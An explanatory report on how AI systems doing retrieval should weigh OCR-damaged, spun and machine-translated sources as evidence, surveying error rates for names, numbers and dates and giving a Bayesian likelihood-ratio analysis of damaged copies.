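# How language models should weigh corrupted and machine-translated sources as evidence

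## What are corrupted, spun and round-trip-translated sources, and how often do assistants meet them?

A corrupted source is a text that scanning, translation or automatic rewording has altered. A scan of an 1893 newspaper may show "1898" in the dateline, and a machine translation of a Portuguese company's annual report may replace one unit of weight with another. Editors of old manuscripts have worked with faulty copies for centuries and rarely throw one away, because even a careless scribe may have copied from a good original. Language models now face a similar problem. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer many questions using web pages they fetch at the time, and some of those pages are faulty copies.

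### How an assistant finds and cites a page

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and gives them to the model, which uses them to answer a question. Products differ, and companies publish little about their own, but the usual sequence is as follows.

1. The model turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software downloads some of them.
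3. A converter strips each page to plain text, dropping menus, pictures and layout as best it can.
4. The software cuts long texts into passages and scores each one for closeness to the question, either by shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning.
5. The best-scoring passages go into the model's input beside the question, each with a label for the page it came from.
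6. The model writes an answer and attaches the labels to its statements. The reader sees them as links.

No step compares a page with its original. The scoring favors passages that closely match the question, so a garbled passage about the right bridge will usually rank above a clean passage about a different one. Step 3 also discards clues that the text is unreliable. A person looking at a scan can see that the last digit of a year is smudged, but the model typically receives a clear "8".

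Assistants also cite a wide range of sites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. About 91% of the 2,848 answers carried citations, nine on average, and ChatGPT's answers averaged nearly 15. Of the web domains cited, 59% appeared only once. A reader has probably never heard of most of these sites and has no track record to judge them by.

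### How the damage arises

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts scanned pages into text by matching shapes on the page to characters. Faded ink and old typefaces produce wrong matches ("rn" for "m", "8" for "3"), and a program that misses the gap between two newspaper columns will run their lines together. Readers can often spot a misread word but rarely a misread digit, because nearly any string of digits is a possible number. Some literatures are digitized mainly through OCR. When Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *MameLoshnLM*, gathered 915 million words of good Yiddish to train a language model, about 720 million came from scanned books.

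Software can cause similar damage when it extracts text from ordinary web pages. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large multilingual collection of web text, native or fluent speakers read random documents in 23 languages and marked those with stray navigation text, run-together headings or truncated passages. An estimated 29–43% of the English documents had such defects, which mostly leave the facts intact.

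A machine translation program has to choose a sense for each word, a gender for each pronoun and a spelling for each foreign name, and it can choose wrongly and still produce a fluent sentence. Round-trip translation, which takes a text into another language and back, gives every detail two chances to go wrong. It also turns quotations into paraphrases while leaving the quotation marks in place. Some people do this to disguise copying, but it also happens by accident when a site takes an article that was translated from English and translates it back.

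Spun text is text that software has reworded, often to hide that someone copied it. Older programs replace words with listed synonyms, which leaves odd phrases. A language model asked to rewrite or translate a page leaves few such phrases, but it can drop, merge or add material. Such errors appeared in Wikipedia translations from the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate articles with the help of language models. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, the editor Ilyas Lebleu spot-checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and new sentences with no source. One draft, on a French noble family, cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family. The association's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, conceded that errors occur and said its translators must check their work against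 the cited sources. A second model now compares each finished draft with the original article.

### Reliability, fidelity and relevance

Suppose an assistant finds a badly scanned harbour authority report that gives the number of ships that called in 1931. Whether the assistant should use the figure depends on three separate things.

Source reliability is how often the original author's or publisher's statements are true. It is presumably high for harbour authorities, since counting ships is part of their job. Copy fidelity is how likely a detail in the copy is to match the original text. A detail is a single checkable item, such as a name, number, date, unit or quotation. Here fidelity may be poor for the figure and excellent for the harbour's name, which recurs on every page. Relevance is whether the passage bears on the question, and it is the only one of the three that the scoring in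 step 4 is meant to measure.

Each can be high while the others are low. A flawless transcript of a gossip column has perfect fidelity but little reliability, and a mangled census table has the reverse. People easily confuse the two because a person's bad spelling is some evidence of carelessness. But spelling mistakes introduced by scanning or translation aren't the author's, so they aren't evidence about whether the author got the facts right.

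The rest of this report also distinguishes surface damage, which makes a text read badly but leaves its facts intact, from content damage, which changes the facts a text states, whether or not it still reads well. For example, an invented original might read, "The bridge at Harlow Ferry opened on 14 May 1893 and cost £48,000." Four copies of it might read as follows.

| | Facts intact | Facts changed |
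|---|---|---|
| Reads well | "Harlow Ferry's bridge opened on 14 May 1893, at a cost of £48,000." | "Harlow Ferry's bridge opened on 14 May 1898, at a cost of £48,000." |
| Reads badly | "Tbe bridge of Harlow Ferry has opened itself the 14 May 1893 and costed £48,000." | "Tbe bridge of Harlow Boat has opened itself the 14 May 1898 and costed £43,000." |

The clumsy sentence with 1893 is as useful as the original to a reader who wants the date, while the smooth one with 1898 is worse than no source because it gives the wrong year. A reader who has only the copy can't tell whether its facts are intact. Clumsy prose is still some warning, since the process that garbled the grammar may have garbled the numbers too. Fluent prose is less reassuring than it used to be, because translation programs and language models now write fluently whether or not they have kept the facts.

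### How much of the web is like this

The best-known estimate of how much of the web is machine-translated is out of date. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) is based on crawls made between December 2017 and February 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Thompson and colleagues started with ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs built by converting web sentences into multilingual embeddings and pairing those that lay close together. They then merged pairs that shared a sentence, so if an English sentence matched a Spanish one and also a Portuguese one, all three went into a single group. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, in 2.2 billion groups.

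Of the sentences for which the method found a translation, 57.1% belonged to groups spanning three or more languages. The method found no translation for most sentences on the web. It found one for only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones.

The evidence that machines did the translating is indirect but fairly strong. Thompson and colleagues scored a million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions using quality estimation, which predicts a translation's errors without comparing it to a correct one. Sentences that existed in just two languages averaged 74.5 points, compared with 68.3 for those in eight or more, and the drop appeared in all eight directions. Few publishers would pay people to produce bad translations into that many languages. The sentences in eight or more languages were also shorter and more predictable, and were more often chatty opinion. The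 team looked up 100 of them on the web and found that most came from low-effort articles on subjects like tips for new boat owners, apparently written in English for advertising money and then translated in bulk.

Sentences in the ten languages with the least text belonged to translation groups averaging 8.6 languages, against 4.0 for the ten with the most. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in lower-resource languages. They are probably right, but they had no count of total sentences for the 36 smallest languages, so they couldn't compute the share directly for those. The matching tool also scores machine translations as closer to their originals than human translations, which would tend to bring more machine translations into the collection.

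Most later counts cover a single language or region. Katz and colleagues audited the Yiddish part of mC4, a web corpus widely used to train language models. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, and checked hundreds of domains by hand. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, another 21.9% were Hebrew mislabeled as Yiddish, and only 42.2% came from known Yiddish sources. The audit is from 2026, but mC4 is about five years older, so these figures too describe the earlier web.

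The South Slavic languages offer better evidence of change over time. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) crawled seven national webs in 2024 with almost the same procedure as in 2021 and 2022. Sites full of machine-generated or machine-translated text made up a much larger share of the 2024 crawl, so the team now inspects the biggest sites in every language by hand.

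Manual counts can be unreliable too. The readers for *HPLT 3.0* also marked "unnatural" text, a category that included keyword lists and boilerplate as well as very obvious machine translation. The estimates ranged from 0–1% for Catalan to 24–30% for Czech. But one Czech reader marked 34% of documents and another 1%, so the Czech estimate may reflect differences between readers more than the amount of unnatural text on the Czech web.

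Wikipedia matters here because assistants cite it so often; it was the most-cited domain in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit. Its smaller editions rely heavily on automation. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's own translation tool had produced them. The rate was 13.3% overall and 41.5% in Swahili (44 of 106 articles), while most European editions were at 7% or below. These flags show how an article was produced, not whether it is accurate, and many flagged articles may be accurate. In the Greenlandic edition, however, Eurac Research's *Greenland*, drawing on a 2025 MIT report, describes pages that non-speakers had filled using translation tools, with factual absurdities and meaningless words that looked like Greenlandic only to outsiders.

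Since 2022, language models have added another kind of machine-produced text to the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors over 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' known error rates. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share was higher for English-only pages (32.8%) than for pages with no English (17.0%), the opposite of the pattern for machine translation. These figures don't measure how much text is corrupted, because much of the AI text is presumably original writing and not an altered version of an earlier source. The method also treats pages from before 2022 as almost free of AI text, so the estimate includes very few translations from older engines.

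Search ranking pushes a lot of junk out of sight, so the pages that assistants cite are a better guide to what they meet than any crawl. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract text from 19,154 cited pages, and a detector classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The researchers treat the overall figure as a lower bound because the detector missed about three in ten articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. Almost all the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited domains. Search rank may not fully explain which pages get cited. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites an audit by Kakimov and colleagues in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, favoured AI-generated documents even after the auditors allowed for rank.

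Neither audit counted machine translations, spun pages or bad scans. Allaham and Diakopoulos also had to leave out PDFs and images, which include most scanned documents, and they asked only English questions relevant to the United States. We can therefore only infer how often assistants meet damaged copies. They probably meet them occasionally when answering popular questions in English, and much of the time when answering questions about local affairs in Swahili or Yiddish.

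### Two opposite mistakes

An assistant that reads such a page can repeat a mangled detail as fact. For example, it might read that the Harlow Ferry bridge opened in 1898, which is five years off, and repeat that date with a link to the page. A careful user who follows the link finds the same wrong date there and becomes more confident in it.

The other mistake is over-discounting, which means giving a sound source too little weight because it reads badly or is a translation. Users seldom notice this, because the answer doesn't show which pages the assistant passed over. The loss is greatest when a clumsy copy is the only copy. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) gives an example of excessive suspicion. An AI agent searched 26.5 million Slovak web documents for defects. Some of its finds were real, including a machine-generated content farm that made up 5.32%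 of the collection. The agent also reported a network of sites as a machine-translated farm. A native speaker who didn't know where the documents came from read 14 documents from the network for language and usefulness, though not for factual accuracy, and found one defective.

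## Which details does translation or rewriting damage?

A translated sentence can get the name right and the year wrong. The risk to each detail depends largely on how much work the translator has to do on it. A phone number only needs copying, which usually works. A sum of money in Chinese needs converting, because Chinese groups digits differently from English, and conversion fails fairly often. The translator has to build a new sentence under different grammatical rules to show who hit whom. Errors here are harder to count, but they can reverse the meaning of a story without making it read any worse.

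### Names and other strings that should stay the same

Translation usually preserves names. *Towards English* (2026) covers the translation of legal texts between English and Mizo, a language of north-east India. The model copied 814 of 842 names, case numbers and similar items exactly (96.7%), dropped 13 and altered 15. Some of the alterations matter. The model changed "District Councils" to "District Council", which may be a different body, and "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" to "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973", which is the correct title but not the one the court used. The count covers only items that the reference translation left in their original form. Names that have to change script are presumably riskier, because translating them there and back means respelling them by sound twice.

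Names can survive translation even when the wording around them changes. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026), a Llama model translated sentences back into their original language and kept the names even where the rest of the wording had changed a great deal. Language Log's *Cyclic linguistic attractors?* describes a small experiment from April 2026 in which two sentences of a CNN story went back and forth between English and French in Google Translate. All three people's names were intact at the end, but "fired" had become a longer phrase about relieving someone of her duties. The "acting attorney general" had also become the "interim Attorney General", because job titles are made of ordinary words and software translates them that way.

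Email addresses, account numbers and web addresses should be the easiest details to preserve, since a translator only has to copy them. Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025), in *Do Not Change Me*, tested this with 36,000 computer-generated sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian, each containing one such string. Eight translation systems translated the sentences into the other three languages. EuroLLM 9B, an open European model, left 95.9% of the strings unchanged, compared with 93.3% for Google Translate and only 45.7% for OPUS, a family of much smaller models.

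Google Translate kept over 98% of phone numbers and 99% of ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, but only 86% of email addresses and 87% of codes that mix letters and digits. Models sometimes translated part of a string, dropped characters or repeated a piece of it. In about 3% of sentences with a bank account number, Google Translate got exactly one character wrong. International account numbers contain check digits, so a bank's software would reject most of those errors, but a population figure has no check digits, so a similar error there could go unnoticed.

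### Numbers and large units

Chinese has single words for ten thousand (*wan*) and a hundred million (*yi*), but not for a million or a billion. A translator therefore has to convert a hundred billion dollars to "a thousand *yi*". In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models get such numbers right. They collected sentences from real business data, sorted the numbers into ten types and tested nine open models in both directions. A translation passed if its number matched any correct way of writing it.

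Decimals passed about 99% of the time on average, and identification numbers 97–99%. Large units passed only 82% of the time into Chinese and 78% into English. The paper's abstract gives error rates of up to 20% on large units for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, but the paper's detailed results imply about 26% into Chinese and 13% into English. The best model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, failed on 5% into Chinese and 1% into English. Size didn't reliably help, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 8B model into Chinese but worse into English.

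One test sentence gives a company's revenue, profit, assets and cash. Llama 3.1 8B turned $100 billion of revenue into $10 billion, $350 billion of assets into $35 billion and $13.4 billion of cash into $3.4 billion. The 70B version made the profit ten times too large, and the 405B version did the same to the assets. Nearly all the wrong figures in this example were off by a factor of ten, and none of them looks wrong.

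Fractions were also mistranslated 8% of the time into Chinese and 19% into English, although there were only 45 and 23 of them, respectively. "Five out of six unsafe signals" became six out of five, which is obviously wrong. The change from "ranked 4th place" to "won bronze medal" is harder to notice.

These errors are easy to prevent. Tang and colleagues had a model list each number beside its translation, then used ordinary code to convert both and replace any translated number that didn't match. This raised Llama 3.1 8B to about 96% in both directions. Two translated pages that look the same may therefore differ greatly in reliability if only one publisher ran a check like this.

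### Dates, times and measures

German uses the comma and the point in numbers the opposite way from English, so "123.456" on a German page means 123,456 in English notation. Copying it unchanged into English makes it a thousand times too small. The date "3/7/1986" means 3 July to a British reader and 7 March to an American one, and nothing in the string shows which is right.

In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) tested how well five small models adapt details such as numbers, dates and times between English and German. Each item was scored out of two, with one point for the right value and one for the right local format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92% on numbers into German and 88% into English. On dates it scored 81% into German and 64% into English, and on times about 74% in both directions. The average over all five models was about 50%, and spelling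 out the formatting rules in the prompt raised it by three percentage points.

Those scores overstate the damage, because a correct date written out in words counted as a failure. But some errors did change the facts. "14 Uhr" (2 pm) became 2:30 pm, and some dates were reduced to the month and year. Kaye also lists an output as correct in value although it turned 17/02/2014 into a date in 2024. Unless that is a misprint, it shows that even a careful checker can miss a wrong year.

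A measurement can keep the right number but end up with the wrong unit. Few studies count these errors. The closest category in Tang and colleagues' work is a mixed one that includes megapixels and expressions like "three-fold". Translations in that category failed 7% of the time into Chinese and 13% of the time into English.

### Negation, and who did what to whom

If a translation drops the "not" from "the bridge did not reopen in 1931", the sentence still reads normally but states the opposite of the original. None of these studies measured how often negations are lost. The closest figure comes from Tang and colleagues' test, in which translation of minus signs and other negative numbers failed about 6% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to how often translation loses the meaning of "hardly", "unless" or "failed to", so the true risk is unknown.

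Relations between details are also hard to count, and a test that checks details one at a time will miss errors in them. In the company example, Google Translate got all four amounts right, and Tang and colleagues treat its version as the accurate one. But the output they print leaves out the words "net profit", so the sentence is wrong about the profit. It has revenue that exceeded $100 billion, "reaching $50 million".

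In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B translated a British news item into Thai and back a hundred times. In the original, a lorry driver was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car. The table shows five versions, with each new change in bold.

| Detail | Original | 2 trips | 10 trips | 50 trips | 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
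| Main party | lorry driver | lorry driver | **bus** | bus | **small car** |
| What it gets | a fine | a fine | a fine | **compensation** | compensation |
| Object | load of slabs | **one stone slab** | **large rock** | large rock | large rock |
| What the object does | falls off the vehicle | falls off the vehicle | falls off the vehicle | **hits the vehicle** | hits the vehicle |
| Place | a bend | a bend | a bend | **a city road** | **a road** |
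| Harm | car written off | **car damaged** | **cars swerve off the road** | **damage, explosion** | **accident, explosion** |
| Sum | £50,000 | **up to** £50,000 | **$50,000** | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| What the sum measures | value of the car | value of the car | **the fine** | **the compensation** | the compensation |

All five versions contain the digits "50,000", so a check for that number alone would pass every one. But by the tenth trip, the currency is wrong and the sum has changed from the value of a car to a fine. By the fiftieth, the party at fault has become the victim.

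Most translated pages on the web have probably been translated once or twice, so the second trip is the more realistic guide. The changes there are smaller but still matter. An insurer needs to know whether a car is damaged or written off, and "up to £50,000" is a weaker claim than "£50,000".

### How fast facts disappear

The lorry story is one of the worst cases. Mohamed and colleagues took 150 documents of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news). Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translated them from English into one of six languages and back, up to 100 times. A stronger model then split each result into small claims and checked them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, so losing a detail doesn't necessarily lower it.

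Facts disappeared about five times faster when text was translated through Thai than through French. For Llama, the average change in the score on the news articles was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai. For Mistral, it was −0.007 and −0.038. German and Dutch were close to French, and Vietnamese and Chinese fell between French and Thai. The researchers suggest that the models had seen less text in the languages that did worst.

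These averages are useful for ranking languages, but the loss can't be the same on every trip. At 0.038 a trip, a perfect score would reach zero in under 30 trips. Much of the loss comes early, at least on harder routes. In one set of longer chains, where each round went through two or four languages and a random mix of models, the share of supported claims fell to 5–8% after ten rounds and was 4% after a hundred.

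Temperature and prompt wording both made a clear difference in smaller tests on 30 news articles, with Llama translating into French and back. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word. When it was near zero, factual accuracy fell slightly over the first two round trips and then held steady. At 1.0, accuracy kept falling. Telling the model not to add, omit or change any detail preserved more of the original than simply asking it to translate.

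Spun text can go wrong in much the same way as translated text, even if it stays in its original language. Mohamed and colleagues also had models repeatedly reword 30 articles in English, with instructions to keep the full meaning. The articles steadily became less factually accurate, and were still getting worse after 100 rounds.

### Do the older rates still hold?

The best models of 2026 do little damage to short texts when translating between major languages. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) sent 200 English passages through eight chains of four languages each and back into English. A judge model deducted one point for a slight awkwardness, five for an error that changed the meaning and 25 for a complete loss of meaning. The pass mark was 80. Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, passed 97% of the time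 on chains of major languages such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian.

The best model's pass rate fell to 59% across two translation chains that included languages with little text online. It passed 78.5% of the time on a chain through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40% on one through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The next-best model passed 32% of the time on these two chains, and several others almost never passed. The pass mark is lenient, since a passage with one wrong year would lose only about five points.

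A medical study reports better results for smaller languages. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had four leading models translate 22 patient documents into eight languages and back. The average similarity to the original was between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on the model, and Tagalog and Haitian Creole did about as well as Spanish. But these were formal leaflets on a single round trip, which is an easier test than a chain of four languages. The score also uses embeddings to compare overall meaning, so one wrong dose in a long leaflet would barely change it. This makes the study weak evidence about details, though it is good evidence about the gist.

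Text still drifts when cheaper models translate it repeatedly. In *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, Kopanov and Atanasova (2026) put 200 passages of 200–250 words through ten round trips with Google Translate, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano. The output stayed fluent, but even the best combination scored only 0.646 on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. That score doesn't show how many facts were wrong. When the researchers read samples, they found that xCOMET penalizes harmless rewording too much and changes to important legal terms too little.

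Kopanov and Atanasova found that some systems did most of their damage at the start, some kept drifting, and some reached a version that no longer changed. In the French experiment on Language Log, the text also stopped changing after a couple of cycles. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that GPT-4o mini, when translating through French, settled early on one version or alternated between two nearly identical ones. A stable text can still be inaccurate, because it may retain errors from the first round trip.

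Recent models look weakest on long documents, but the best evidence comes from editing rather than translation. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models pairs of tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it again. The documents were mostly several pages long. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 kept 94–97% of the content after one such round trip and 72–81% after ten.

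The damage was much worse in longer documents. After ten round trips, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (word pieces, so somewhat fewer words) and 60% on those of about 10,000. Most of the losses came from a few trips in which the score fell by ten points or more. Weaker models mainly deleted material, while the strongest mainly kept it but introduced errors. Errors may be worse than deletions for a later reader, who could take a wrong date as correct.

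None of these studies measures how many names, dates and numbers a leading model gets wrong when it translates a long document repeatedly. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, and progress has been quick. On Laban and colleagues' test, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 15% to 72% in 16 months. A single translation between major languages by a good current model probably does far less damage than the 2025 figures suggest. Damage remains a much greater concern for small languages, old tools, and long or repeatedly processed documents.

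### A rough ranking

The studies used different models, languages and scoring rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. This order is partly a judgement and takes into account how hard an error is to notice.

| Risk | Detail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High | Idioms, slang and exact wording | Models passed 31% of informal passages on average, against 62% of those testing basic meaning (Skorobogat and colleagues) |
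| High | Who did what, and what a figure refers to | Clear examples but no separate error rate (Mohamed and colleagues) |
| High | Large units, where languages group digits differently | 18–22% failed on average (Tang and colleagues) |
| Medium | Dates and times | The best small model lost 19–36% of points, some only for format (Kaye) |
| Medium | Fractions | 8–19% failed, from few examples (Tang and colleagues) |
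| Medium | Email addresses, web addresses and mixed codes | Google Translate altered or lost 11–14% (Wisniewski and colleagues) |
| Low | Names that keep their spelling | About 3% altered or missing (*Towards English*) |
| Low | Decimals, phone numbers and identification numbers | Mostly 1–3% failed with good tools (Tang and colleagues; Wisniewski and colleagues) |

Negation has no place in the table because nobody in these studies measured it. Quotations belong in the top row, with other exact wording.

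A detail's risk ranking can shift several places depending on the language pair. Large number units are a serious risk between Chinese and English because converting them takes arithmetic. English and French need no such conversion, but *billion* is easy to mistranslate because the French word means a number a thousand times larger. Decimal points are a risk between English and German, but English and Chinese use them the same way. Names are less safe when the two languages use different scripts.

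The tool matters at least as much, and the same tool can do well on one language pair and badly on another. In Wisniewski and colleagues' test, Google's open model MADLAD kept 95% of strings when translating from Polish into English but only 47% from Polish into Ukrainian. EuroLLM kept about 95% on both pairs. Some sentences are also easily damaged whatever the tool. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) treats this as a property of the sentence itself. Its example is a short Turkish sentence about a footballer and a president that moves further from its original meaning each time it is translated into English and back.

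## How much should one damaged copy count?

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that copying has changed a figure, which is about the rate at which Tang and colleagues' small models got large sums wrong. That chance can weaken the figure as evidence by much more than a fifth. The figure might lose four-fifths of its strength and still leave a strong case, or it might lose almost all of it. The loss depends on how reliable the author was and on what the figure could have changed into, and it can be calculated with Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory.

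### From odds to a likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader knows that the invented bridge at Harlow Ferry opened in either 1893 or 1898 and thinks the two years equally likely. The odds are 1 to 1. The reader then finds a page that gives 1893. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the page is to show "1893" if the bridge opened in 1893 than if it opened in 1898. A ratio of 19 turns even odds into 19 to 1 in favor of 1893, or 95%. With the same ratio, a reader who started with good reasons to believe 1898, at odds of 10 to 1, would end at 19 to 10 in favor of 1893, or about 66%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, because the page was just as likely to show "1893" either way.

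For a damaged copy, the ratio depends on three quantities:

- **r** is source reliability, here the chance that the original states the true value.
- **e** is the chance that copying changed the detail, so copy fidelity is 1 − e.
- **k** is the number of wrong values that could appear instead, all equally likely. For the last digit of a year, k is 9.

The copy can show the true value in two ways. Usually the author got it right and the copying preserved it, which has probability r(1 − e). Very occasionally the author got it wrong and a copying error happened to land on the one right value out of k, which has probability (1 − r)e/k. Call the total s:

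s = r(1 − e) + (1 − r)e/k

The copy shows a wrong value with probability 1 − s. Since the k wrong values are equally likely, each one appears with probability (1 − s)/k. Dividing s by this gives the likelihood ratio for the value shown against any one rival:

likelihood ratio = ks/(1 − s)

The table gives the ratio for an author who is right 95% of the time.

| Chance that copying changed the detail (e) | Nine possible wrong values (k = 9) | One possible wrong value (k = 1) |
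|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 84 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 29 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 | 1 |

### Why it matters where the errors fall

The right-hand column covers details like "million" in a text where the only plausible mistake is "billion". With a 20% chance of a copying error, the ratio is 3.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 77%. In the middle column, the same error rate gives a ratio of 29, which raises it to 97%.

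The copy is about equally likely to be wrong in both cases (24% with nine rivals, 23% with one). But nine rivals share that 24%, so each gets less than 3%, while a single rival gets all 23%. Errors do the most harm when they always substitute the same rival. If half of all copies swap "million" and "billion", reading one is no better than tossing a coin. If half of all copies change the last digit of a year at random, a copy is still eight times more likely to show a given digit when that digit is correct than when any particular rival is.

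The ratio of 29 compares the digit shown with only one alternative at a time. A reader who began with all ten digits equally likely would end up only 76% sure of the digit shown, because the other nine, though each unlikely, together have a 24% chance. The 97% applies only if other evidence has already narrowed the choice to two digits.

Real errors are rarely spread evenly, so the strength of a damaged copy as evidence depends on which readings are being compared. Suppose a scanner confuses 3 and 8 a fifth of the time, and the author's own rare mistakes could produce any digit. A copy that shows "1898" then favors 1898 over 1893 by only 3.9 to 1, but over 1891 by 137 to 1. For a sum of money translated from Chinese, the main alternatives to consider are figures ten times larger and ten times smaller.

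### A copy as a link in a chain

Lawyers faced this problem long before software developers did, because witnesses often report things at second hand. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982), worked out likelihood ratios for such chains of inference. They insist on separating an event from testimony about it. If a witness says the defendant was at the scene, a juror must first use that testimony to judge whether the defendant was there, and then judge how strongly being there suggests guilt. With a damaged page, the reader has an extra step before these, which is to infer the original text from the characters on the screen.

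One of their results is that the position of a weak link in a chain doesn't matter, provided each step depends only on the one before it. The formula for s behaves the same way, since swapping r and 1 − e doesn't change the answer. An author who is right 95% of the time, read through a copy with a 20% error rate, deserves exactly as much weight as an author who is right 80% of the time, read through a copy with a 5% error rate. Most readers would probably prefer the second page because it looks cleaner. With nine rivals, a perfect copy of an author who is right only 60% of the time has a ratio of 13.5, less than half the ratio of 29 for the damaged copy of the 95% author. An assistant that prefers the perfect copy in that case is discounting the damaged one too heavily.

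Each extra link also weakens the evidence. *Dwindling Confirmation*, by Roche and Shogenji, proves this for all thirteen of the main measures of evidential support that philosophers have proposed. The proof assumes screening-off, which here means that once a reader knows what the original says, the copy gives no further evidence about the bridge. It also assumes that no link is certain. Under those conditions, a copy showing "1893" supports "the original said 1893" more strongly than it supports "the bridge opened in 1893".

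Screening-off, the assumption that a copy adds no evidence beyond its original, is reasonable for a scanner, which has no independent information about the document's subject. It can fail when a language model translates a page and corrects a wrong date without noting the change. The copy may then be more accurate than the original, but it is partly evidence about the model's prior beliefs.

Schum and Martin also found that rare events need more credible witnesses. Suppose an event is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty, with chances of either 40% given guilt and 10% given innocence, or 4% and 1%. A perfect witness's report would be equally strong evidence in both cases. But if a witness reports the event 90% of the time when it happens and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the report has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in the first case and only 1.2 in the second, because most reports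 of a very rare event are false alarms. A garbled sentence about the bridge collapsing on its opening day must therefore come from a more reliable copy to count as much as a garbled sentence about rain.

Their analysis of hearsay also includes the possibility that A attributes a statement to B when B said nothing of the kind. This happened in the translated Wikipedia articles that contain new, unsourced sentences. The formula for s doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that the original gave some value for the detail.

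### Partly reliable sources

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show that in ordinary arguments the strength of a message and the reliability of its source should interact like factors in a multiplication. This limits how far a partly reliable source can move a reader, however strong its message. For damaged copies, setting r to 1 gives the limit. With a 20% error rate, even an author who is never wrong gives a ratio of only 36 with nine rivals and 4 with one. Because r is already at its maximum, learning that the author was a leading expert can't raise these ratios, though finding a better scan can.

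People's judgements roughly follow this pattern. In Hahn and colleagues' first experiment, 97 school students in Wales rated short dialogues. In one, a speaker argued that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Both the amount of evidence and the source affected the ratings, and strong evidence from a good source scored higher than the two separate effects would predict.

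In the second experiment, 120 university students read claims about an energy drink from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. Vague endorsements changed their beliefs much more when they came from the watchdog. But when the text was full of specific figures, the source made no significant difference. If language models react the same way, precise numbers in a poor copy could persuade them too easily. Neither experiment used damaged text, so this is only a possibility.

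Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a simpler model of a doubtful source. An instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth, and the user doesn't know which. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, the instrument has a 50% chance of being reliable, and a randomizer reports "true" half the time. One report of "true" then raises the claim's probability to 75%.

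This model suits a thermometer that may be broken, but suits a damaged document badly. In the model, a reliable instrument never errs, so one proven mistake shows that the instrument is a randomizer and that its other reports are worthless. An assistant that reasoned this way would throw out a whole newspaper because the scanner had misread one price. Copying errors usually affect some details and not others, so e should be the rate of errors among details rather than a judgment of the whole document.

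### Weighing one detail at a time

The worst of the four Harlow Ferry copies reads, "Tbe bridge of Harlow Boat has opened itself the 14 May 1898 and costed £43,000." The place name, year and cost are wrong, but the sentence is still good evidence that a bridge opened. If the original text had been about something else, the software would have had to invent the bridge, the opening and the price.

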